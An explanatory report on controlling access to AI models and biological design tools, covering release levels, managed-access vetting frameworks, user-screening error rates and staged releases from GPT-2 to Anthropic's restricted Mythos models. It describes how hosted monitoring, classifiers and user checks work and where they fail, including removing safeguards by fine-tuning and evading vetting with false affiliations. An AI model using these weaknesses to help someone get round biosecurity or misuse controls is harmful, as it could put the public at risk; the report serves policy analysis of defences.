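# Controlling who can obtain AI models and biological design software

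## What can be withheld: code, training data, weights and hosted access

Distribution controls determine who may obtain an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in what form and on what terms. Developers, hosting websites and governments use them to limit misuse. A company may keep its model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, a university group may ask for a name and an institutional address before sharing a model, and a state may require a licence to export one. The controls apply to two kinds of software. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on almost any subject. Biological design tools, which some writers call biological AI tools, learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. Researchers use them to develop vaccines and drugs, but biosecurity specialists worry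 that somebody could use some of them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

Access controls need a chokepoint, a step that most users must pass to obtain a capability and that few enough parties control that they can refuse access. The possible chokepoints depend on what a model consists of and which parts are already outside the developer's control.

### The parts of a trained model

A model has three parts. The code sets out the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and the procedure for training it. The training data are the examples it learns from, such as web pages or protein sequences. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data.

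*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes what each part allows its holder to do. Code alone shows how the developers built the model, which may be all that a journal's reviewers need to judge what is new in it, but the model can't make predictions until someone trains it. With both code and data, a technically competent person with enough computing power can produce a model that performs as well as the original. A developer who publishes both and withholds only the weights is therefore relying on the cost of training to deter imitators. This cost is a deterrent when a training run costs millions of dollars, but hardly at all when it costs a few thousand.

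Withholding the data can work even where training is cheap. If the developer trained on measurements that nobody else has, the published code is of limited use to an imitator, and whoever controls the data controls who can reproduce the model. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of the data behind them.

The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. Anyone who has both, along with suitable computers, can run the model without the training data or a training budget. They can also share it, remove the developer's safeguards, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to add or restore abilities. Nobody oversees any of this. For these reasons, Carter and Butchello regard the weights as a critical point for managing access.

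The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models described as open source are only open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights but the developer keeps the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with the code for running them but not the code for training them, and their licence is restrictive.

### From private models to open files

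*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model.) Staged release is a timetable for moving through the other levels, and Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their version of the scale. The table below follows their version and most of its examples, and adds gated download, in which the developer releases files only to people who register or get its approval.

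| Release option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing | All use, since only its own staff run the model | Everything |
| Hosted access through an app or website (Midjourney v7) | Outputs | Accounts, requests and outputs | It can alter the model, add filters, suspend a user or end the service |
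| Hosted access through an API (Claude 4) | Outputs, which customers can build into their own products | Requests and outputs, though perhaps not the customer's own users | The same, for each customer |
| API with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | A customised variant that stays on the provider's computers | Also the data that the customer trains on | It can also reject the training or withdraw the variant |
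| Gated download (AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind) | The weights, after a check | Who received them, but not what they do with them | It can turn away new applicants; against existing holders it has only the licence |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | The weights, with no check | Little beyond the number of downloads | It can publish a better version, which users may ignore |
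| Fully open | Weights, code and data, with no limits on use | Little beyond the number of downloads | As for open weights, and without licence terms to invoke |

The main division in this scale is whether files leave the developer's computers. If they stay there, the developer can offer what the literature calls structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Carter and Butchello write that a host can count a user's queries, look for odd patterns, ask heavy users for further verification, and screen requests for features such as a high-risk pathogen. It can log what it flags, question the user or have the model refuse. They add that many of these methods are underdeveloped, so monitoring may not detect misuse reliably. Hosting has a better-established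 advantage when a model needs fixing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while a developer of open weights cannot ensure that anyone adopts it.

Once recipients have the files, the developer relies on their promise not to share them. A licence can forbid sharing but can't prevent copying. For the riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature on the licence instead of a click. They also mention a technical compromise, in which approved users work with the weights inside a protected environment that blocks export. If a developer publishes everything, some version will probably remain available permanently.

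A developer can offer different levels of access to the same model. Google DeepMind lets any user query a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API but reserves the downloadable weights for academic and other non-commercial users. Evolutionary Scale, a company that makes protein models, offers ESM3 through an API and openly releases a smaller version for academic research. Access to data can be restricted too. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Carter and Butchello generalise from such cases to a scheme of managed access, with stricter conditions for riskier tools and for users who receive more of the tool.

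Even the top row of the table holds only if the files are not stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

A more open release does not always reach more users, because a download is useless to someone without the computers to run it or the skill to set it up. Carter and Butchello make this point in favour of APIs, which can bring a tool to more people than open files would because they supply the computers and demand less expertise. Hosting lets the developer monitor each user, which can help prevent misuse, but it also gives access to people who could never have run the files themselves.

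### How language models and biological design tools differ

Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading language models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most biological tools are far smaller. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, catalogued 1,196 models from September 2024 onwards. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (roughly, weights), though the two largest biology-specific ones, Evo 2 and a model in the xTrimo series, have 40 billion and 100 billion. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for a minority of the models, ranging from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A training run at the upper end costs millions of dollars but uses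 about a hundredth of the compute needed for a frontier language model. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models, which learn general patterns from sequences, take about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

These figures show why an early proposal for controlling AI, watching for very large training runs, fits biology badly. Training a frontier language model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a government can hope to find the developers this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, extended the idea to biology. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the order required anyone who used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a model primarily on biological sequence data to report on cybersecurity, adversarial testing and other risk management.

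In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) compared that line with the computation used to train RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts how a protein folds. RoseTTAFold has 130 million parameters and was trained for four weeks on eight graphics processors. Anyone could then rent these from Google's cloud service for about $1,270 a month each, so the whole run would have cost about $10,000. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $63 million to train. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 270 times below the reporting line (the paper rounds this up to three orders of magnitude). At the same prices, a developer would have had to spend some $2.7 million before the duty applied.

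The largest biological models of 2026 would cross that threshold, but a lower one would not necessarily catch the dangerous tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that a compute threshold makes sense for chatbots because compute strongly predicts what they can do, but that it is unclear whether the same is true of biological tools. Recent results give reason to doubt that it is. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and Epoch AI judges that data supply and quality limit the field more than compute does.

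A few well-funded companies build the frontier language models, and they have commercial reasons to keep the weights private whatever they think about misuse. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, though companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classes as notable, a group that includes the frontier language models. Academics have incentives to share their work rather than keep it secret. Carter and Butchello note that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available. Moulange and colleagues add that a regulator can easily identify the few companies able to build something like GPT-4, whereas biological developers are spread across many countries and often lack the money and expertise for strong cybersecurity.

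Advanced biological tools take more skill to use than a chatbot, which accepts requests in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists what users often have to do: choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical outputs. The need for these skills has been an informal barrier to using software that is otherwise free to download. AI agents, language models that can plan and operate other programs, may weaken that barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents for the research organisation RAND and found them capable of initial interactions with biological tools. This suggests that control over language models will increasingly affect who can use biological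 tools, but it falls well short of showing that an agent can carry a novice through to a working design. Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of design ability.

Controls on biological tools may also have to stop different people than controls on chatbots. Concern about chatbots centres on novices gaining skills they lacked. GovAI observes that some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, and Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced, technically competent groups. These groups are also the most likely to be able to retrain a small model if they are denied access to it.

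### When a refusal works

A chokepoint works when three conditions hold together:

1. **Few holders.** The parties that can supply the capability are few enough that all of them can refuse.
2. **No ready substitute.** The person refused cannot get another model or tool, free of the control, that does nearly the same job.
3. **An enforceable refusal.** The holder can recognise a user or request that it ought to turn away, and can make the refusal stick.

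A large model that its developer offers only as a hosted service, such as Claude 4, meets the first condition well so long as nobody steals the weights, because one company holds them and rebuilding the model would be very expensive. It meets the third condition in part. The provider can close accounts and filter requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate. It meets the second condition least well, because the best open-weight models, they estimate, trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Refusing someone access may therefore delay them, by an amount that depends on the task.

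RoseTTAFold meets none of the conditions. Its developers published it, so its holders are no longer a short list of people and nobody can refuse access. Protein engineering is also one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's catalogue, so other tools for related work are easy to find. If the developers had instead kept RoseTTAFold on a university server, they would have needed staff to check users and money to run the machines. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium considers that cost prohibitive for the academic groups that commonly build such tools, and concludes that managed access is probably not the most appropriate measure for current ones. Carter and Butchello also take the expense seriously, and ask funders to provide cheap or free hosting. Subsidies would help with enforcement but not with the second condition, since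 a rival could train something similar with public protein data and about $10,000.

Withholding a small model could work if its developers trained it on new laboratory measurements, especially of pathogens, that they have not published, because a rival would have to repeat the experiments. Carter and Butchello place tools trained on such data at a higher risk level, since the data may give them abilities that no other tool has. Some of the few small models that could be withheld effectively may therefore be among the tools with the strongest case for control, provided that the developer decides before publishing either the data or the weights.

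## Vetting the users of biological design tools

A developer who withholds a biological tool usually still wants other scientists to use it, so someone has to decide which ones. Under managed access, the developer rates how much the tool could help someone cause harm, then chooses whether to hand over the full model or host it, checks each applicant as thoroughly as that risk and the type of access require, monitors the people it lets in, and acts on warnings.

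Carter and Butchello work through these steps in their framework for NTI. They began with six case studies, interviewing people who had introduced or considered managed access to biological data or software. They then interviewed fifteen more people about managed access and an outline of the framework, and participants in a virtual workshop in September 2025 commented on a full draft. The framework therefore reflects expert opinion about what would be workable, and the project did not test the checks on real or simulated applicants.

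### Rating the tool

The framework has four risk levels. A tool's level depends first on its misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning anything it can do that would help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, more durable or harder to detect. To help developers recognise these, Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The level can then rise if the developer used new experimental data instead of public data, if the tool can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it generalises across many organisms.

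The example for level 1, the lowest, is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules. The level 2 example is a large foundation model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences. It is useful across many domains of life, but nobody has validated its outputs in a laboratory. The level 3 example is a tool that redesigns adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, so that a patient's existing immunity does not block it. The tool probably would not work for other viruses. A level 4 example would be something like a model that its developers trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of how different variants behave.

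The two middle examples show how much judgement a rating takes. The foundation model gets a lower level than the gene-therapy model, even though it generalises far more widely and generality is one of the listed risk factors. This seems to be because the gene-therapy model has one worrying ability by design, while nobody has shown that the foundation model has it. If so, a later experiment could raise the foundation model's level after the developer has given the weights to a broad group of people.

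A thorough assessment would draw on people who know how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one. Carter and Butchello accept that many developers cannot get such help, and offer their scenarios and risk factors as a substitute. They want developers to start the assessment before training, while they can still plan and budget for a hosted version. EBRC, the engineering biology consortium that doubts whether managed access suits current tools, instead wants US agencies to start by defining the dangerous capabilities. It argues that without well-defined threat models, nobody can say which tools merit control, who should manage access or who should receive it. In practice the two positions are close. Carter and Butchello's NTI framework leaves level 1 tools entirely open, and they expect few tools at levels 3 and 4, while EBRC expects tools that deserve stricter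 control to appear in the near to medium term.

### Matching the check to the form of access

The checks on someone who wants the full model get stricter with each level. Anyone may have a level 1 tool. Level 2 tools are limited to identifiable, legitimate users. At level 3, those users must also have a reason for access, and at level 4, they need a specific project that requires the tool. A developer that hosts the tool behind an API can apply the check from one level down. For example, a level 4 tool would then require a reason for access but no verified project.

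The one-level reduction in user checks for hosted tools reflects the control a developer keeps by hosting a tool rather than releasing its weights. The initial check matters less because the host can still notice a user it should have refused. This only works if someone monitors use, so Carter and Butchello make "appropriate oversight" a condition of hosted access. A laboratory that put a level 4 tool behind an API and never looked at its logs would have relaxed the check without justification. Carter and Butchello give no calculation for making the reduction exactly one level, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

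To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer automatically confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a connection with a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation may be enough. When the user also needs a reason for access, the developer verifies identity more strictly, for instance by video call or government identification, and looks for evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. At this step the developer accepts evidence that the user is an active scientist in place of checking the reason itself. The developer looks at the work only at the final step, by examining grant documents, confirming that the institution supports or oversees the project,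 or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello took this pattern from companies that make DNA to order. These companies confirm a customer's affiliation before supplying harmless sequences and investigate further when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. For the riskier orders, they often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, a stricter check than any in the NTI framework. The framework is more lenient because software supplies no physical material, but it makes an exception for tools connected to laboratory robots, which may need additional oversight.

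Licence terms should also become stricter as risk increases. Recipients of a level 2 model may share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and recipients of level 3 and 4 models may not share them at all. No standard licence of this kind exists for biological tools. The framework gives less detail on what a host should do when monitoring turns up something suspicious, though a few project participants suggested a link with law enforcement.

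### Checking people instead of sequences

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, develop these later steps and argue that a host should rely more on checking whether it can trust the person making a request than on filtering content. A content filter has to identify dangerous biological designs, and they maintain that no current system can do so reliably. Users can get round keyword filters. Comparing an output with the sequences of known pathogens finds close relatives but necessarily misses designs that resemble nothing known. Software that predicts what a sequence does is incomplete and cannot reliably predict whether the result would be toxic or cause disease.

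Feldman and colleagues model their approach on banking. Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account (the know-your-customer rule) and then watch the account for suspicious patterns. Monitoring can catch a customer who turns to crime after the identity check, and the identity check lets the bank trace an alarm to a person. Feldman and colleagues apply both to biological tools in three tiers.

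In the first tier, a researcher applies through an employer or university instead of directly to the host. The institution confirms who the researcher is, assesses the proposed use and vouches for both. The host decides which institutions to trust and applies stricter criteria for riskier tools. An institution may also sponsor a visitor or an independent researcher, and takes responsibility for that person's conduct. People on a US government sanctions or terrorism list, and people with a conviction under biological weapons law, are automatically denied access.

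The second tier screens outputs and uses the declared purpose to interpret them. A scientist who has registered an influenza vaccine project will generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If a scientist who registered a study of mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the mismatch leads to a closer review, during which the host can withhold the output. The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flags or activity that drifts away from the stated research. In both tiers, software flags the activity and a human decides whether to suspend the user.

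Users who misuse a tool would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for everyone there. Hosts would share a list of the people and institutions they had removed, so that a banned user could not move to another platform. Feldman and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, as a precedent. Under that program, federal law bars certain people outright, and registered institutions control day-to-day access. Hosts could adopt the three tiers voluntarily through their terms of service, and federal funders could later make them a condition of grants.

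Feldman and colleagues make a persuasive case against relying on content filters, but they do not show that checks on people work better, because they do not compare the two methods on the same users or requests. A host can see what a protein resembles but cannot see a user's intention. Their proposal also keeps the imperfect filters as its second tier. The influenza example supports the narrower claim that a filter is more useful when the host knows who is asking and why. In their banking analogy, they observe that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite identity checks. This is evidence that honest customers tolerate the checks, but it is little evidence of how many criminals the checks stop. Banks also have a legal duty to carry out these checks, which the hosts of biological tools would not have under a voluntary scheme.

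### Vetting in practice

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, vets researchers who request sensitive materials from a 2025 study of AI protein design and DNA-synthesis screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and critical software. Approved users sign an agreement tailored to the material they will receive, with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to stop managing access.

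Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The arrangement overcame two common obstacles, running costs and journals' demand for openness. Few academic groups have a sponsor that could fund such a programme for each new tool they publish.

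The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning to vet users on a larger scale. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine will be an AI system that can plan and carry out multi-step work, from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and preparing regulatory submissions. According to Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, users will face stricter verification as they ask for riskier data or tools. CEPI would need access rules even without biosecurity concerns, because the system will also contain clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary designs. Users who want the full range of data and tools will sign contracts to protect this material, and the same contracts can cover biosecurity.

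CEPI has engaged RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the system, and may add an automated agent to monitor for risks. Sarah Carter co-wrote NTI's framework and advises CEPI on biosecurity, so CEPI's plan is not independent support for the framework. Carter and Olsen write that technical development is "just beginning", so there is no operating experience to learn from yet.

AI companies already vet organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its general models in biological work. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The terms require controls against insider misuse, including periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for monitoring. The customer must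 report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion. The arrangement is close to the first tier Feldman and colleagues propose, because the customer is responsible for its own staff. It depends heavily on what the customer declares, although OpenAI can demand further documents.

A similar programme controls access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that when the model launched in April 2026, OpenAI limited it to organisations that worked on improving human health, did legitimate research and maintained strong security. OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

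Biohub, a research organisation that offers protein models through its own platform, vets only scientists who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences. They fill in its *Request for Research Access* and may wait up to 30 days for approval. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids all users from reconstructing sequences of concern or bypassing the safety controls. However, Biohub also publishes instructions for loading one of its models, ESMC 6B, from the weights, and anyone who runs the model that way does not go through the platform's checks.

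In the anonymised case studies in Carter and Butchello's appendices, smaller organisations mentioned that such arrangements required cloud-computing fees, lawyers' fees for licences and staff time to check each user. Two US national laboratories had no great difficulty with these because they already had computers, contract lawyers and procedures for vetting collaborators. One of them lets outsiders use its most sensitive systems, which link generative models to experiments, only on site and under supervision. The other does not share its epidemic model. Instead, a federal agency submits a scenario, and the laboratory runs it and briefs the agency on the results.

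Most of the interviewees who thought their tools or data posed some risk had reached that view ad hoc, with little guidance. The exception was the epidemic model, whose government sponsor told the laboratory to restrict it. The restriction made publishing harder, because few journals will publish results from a model that readers cannot obtain. Interviewees from other organisations described negotiating with publishers over what to release. Several also wanted standard licences, because an organisation that gathers data and software from many partners has to honour each partner's conditions. One small foundation had spent considerable time and legal fees on its agreements, although it had not yet needed a formal check on users, most of whom it already knew.

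### What a good check would achieve

A host must weigh stopping malicious applicants against turning away legitimate ones. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use a tool, that 5 of them are malicious, and that the host's check stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The check would stop 4 malicious applicants and admit 1, but it would also reject about 500 of the 9,995 legitimate applicants. About one in 126 of the people refused would be malicious.

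Five hundred refusals might be justified if they keep four people away from a uniquely dangerous tool. But if an open tool does nearly the same job, the four will use that instead, and the refusals will achieve very little.

Letting people appeal would leave fewer honest applicants without access but weaken security somewhat. Suppose all 504 rejected applicants appeal, and a human reviewer reinstates 90% of the legitimate ones but also mistakenly reinstates one of the four malicious ones. The number of legitimate scientists without access would fall to about 50, and the number of malicious users would rise from one to two. At an hour per appeal, the reviews would take one person about three months.

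A malicious applicant who is rejected by one host can also try others. If three hosts offer similar tools and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping a malicious applicant, the chance that all three do so is 0.8³, or 51%, so nearly half of those who try all three would get access somewhere. The shared list that Feldman and colleagues propose would only partly help, because it would name users whom a host had removed for misuse but not people who had failed an initial check. Adding failed applicants would solve this, but in this example 125 of every 126 names on the list would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

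Nobody appears to have published real figures to replace these invented ones. There are no data on how many malicious applicants a check on users of biological tools has stopped, how many legitimate scientists it has turned away, or whether it has prevented any misuse. Carter and Butchello's case studies cover how six organisations design access rules, and three of the six were still working theirs out. The number of malicious applicants stopped is the most important figure, but it would be hard to obtain even with good records, because such applicants are presumably rare and those refused have no reason to admit their intent. EBRC recommends voluntary stress tests of customer screening at DNA-synthesis companies. Hosts of biological tools could test their own checks too, by sending themselves applications with false credentials and counting how many succeed.

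### Where vetting breaks

A scientist with a real post, publications and a grant can pass every check in the NTI framework and still intend harm. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this. Their third tier might reveal an insider whose activity departs from the declared project, but they expect slow, careful misuse to be hard to detect. An insider whose legitimate work involves dangerous pathogens would be even harder to detect, because suspicious outputs would match the stated purpose.

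False affiliations are a different problem because the institution itself may be a front. A well-funded state can set one up, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme would not fully prevent this. They find some reassurance in banking, where investigators have ways to trace owners who hide behind layers of companies, but they think their proposal is mainly useful for deterring people who act alone. Moulange and colleagues, however, expect well-resourced and competent groups to be the first to misuse biological tools, as the previous section reported. If they are right, vetting is weakest against the most likely early attackers. It may become more useful if AI agents make the tools easier for individuals to operate.

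Vetting may lapse at small laboratories. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that a basic registration, with a confirmed email address and an affiliation, would burden users very little. But someone has to run it for as long as people want the tool, and the framework expresses doubt that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover could do so consistently. When the student who handled requests graduates, the group may leave new applicants waiting or start approving them without proper review. The problem would be worst for the tools with the highest ratings, because the checks at levels 3 and 4 need more time and judgement. EBRC adds that tool developers are not necessarily equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy, even when they have the time.

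Shared platforms could take over this work from developers, but no common authority issues credentials that every platform would accept. Feldman and colleagues leave each host to decide which institutions it trusts, so a researcher might qualify on one platform but not on another. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, present a working program that screens plans for editing genomes and gives users different tiers of access. It includes an interface for a credentialing authority, but they make no claim about who that authority should be.

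The All of Us programme at the US National Institutes of Health, which gives researchers access to sensitive health and genome data, comes close to the kind of vetting scheme that biological design tools lack. It uses what EBRC calls a passport model. The researcher's institution accepts contractual responsibility for its users. Each researcher takes training, passes an examination and agrees to a code of conduct, and can then start new projects by describing them, without reapplying for access. This works because one body controls the data and can require its own passport, whereas biological tools have many owners in many countries, and no single owner can require a passport for all of them.

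A government could vet users, and EBRC suggests that US national laboratories host high-risk tools under managed access. But Carter and Butchello heard that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to join a platform run by a US agency. One interviewee also thought that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

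### Researchers in poorer countries

Several of the same interviewees objected that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An average error rate can hide this disparity. Suppose that 8,000 of the applicants in the example work at well-known institutions and 2,000 do not. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of the first group and 17% of the second, its overall error rate is still 5%, but 340 of the 500 people wrongly refused come from the smaller group.

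The proposal by Feldman and colleagues would probably make the problem worse. They list signs that a host might use to judge an institution, including a biosafety committee, federally funded research and an existing relationship with the host. A good laboratory abroad may have none of these. A scientist there could look for a sponsor, but would then depend on the goodwill of a better-known institution. Access under current programmes also differs by country. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route to the model for academic laboratories at US universities, while the general route is for organisations with a business or enterprise agreement.

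Carter and Butchello reply that hosted access can widen use, because a poorer laboratory then needs less expertise and no computers of its own. Interviewees gave the example of Galaxy, which hosts a range of data-analysis tools for biologists. The scheme also requires less vetting for hosted tools, so nobody needs to pass a check to use one at level 1 or 2, where Carter and Butchello expect most tools to fall.

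For those tools the reply is good if somebody pays for the hosting and keeps it free or cheap. It is less convincing for scientists who want to modify a model or build it into their own software, since EBRC points out that an API often prevents both. At levels 3 and 4 the reply does not answer the objection, because hosted users still have to prove their legitimacy, and they were never refused for lack of computers.

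For these users, Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated check, to assess what applicants provide. Flexibility helps honest scientists at unknown institutes, but it also makes it easier for someone to get access with a plausible story about a false affiliation. CEPI will have to balance these effects, because it intends its engine for responsible users anywhere in the world. It has promised to define clear, objective criteria in advance. In March 2026, it held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Carter and Olsen report that participants asked for decisions about trusted users to depend on context, under representative and transparent governance.

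## Staged release: trusted users first, the public later

A developer can vet users only in the early stages of a model's release. It can admit a small trusted group, learn from how they use the model, and then let more people in. Staging a release has three purposes. The developer can test its model and safeguards under real use, which turns up problems that in-house testers miss. People who would have to deal with misuse get time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model can break into. And the developer can stop before the next stage if the results are bad.

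A staged release tests the public version only if early users use something close to it. The extra time helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before another company releases a similar model. Stopping a release works best for hosted models, since nobody can recall published weights.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019).

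OpenAI then released versions of the model from smallest to largest. According to its six-month review, it published a version with 124 million parameters in February and one with 355 million in May, and released one with 774 million at the time of the review. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The process took about nine months. OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was out, but it said that bad findings or misuse of the third version might change its plans for the last.

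Four research organisations studied the models during this time, including the full version before its release. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. On a ten-point scale of credibility, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Staging worked as intended here, because a measurement on one version informed the decision about the next.

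The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on alone. It released the full model anyway, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledging that it could not know of every threat.

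By then the full model was no longer hard to imitate. When OpenAI published its August review, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington cooperated by voluntarily holding back large models. But other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI completed its last stage partly to give the field an example of the whole process.

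The lack of known misuse of GPT-2 is weak evidence that staged release prevented any. The model may not have been useful enough to misuse, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably. The clearest benefit of staging was that partners learned about the model while the full version was still private.

### Restricted models in 2026

The companies that stage releases in 2026 keep the weights and give users access to a hosted model. They worry mostly about cybersecurity, because their newest models can find unknown software flaws and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws.

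On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview only through a programme called Project Glasswing (Quartz, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software.

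On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by the damage an attack could do, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. According to the same post, a public release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

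One week later, on 9 June, it released a model of this class to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5. If a request looks like harmful cyber work, they block Fable 5 from answering, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it for defensive work.

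The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and still does not have its full cyber abilities. Anthropic has also limited later Mythos models to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for that model through separate verification programmes. Customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some customers in the cyber programme have existing agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data, and these remain in place until Anthropic introduces a way to monitor data on customers' own systems.

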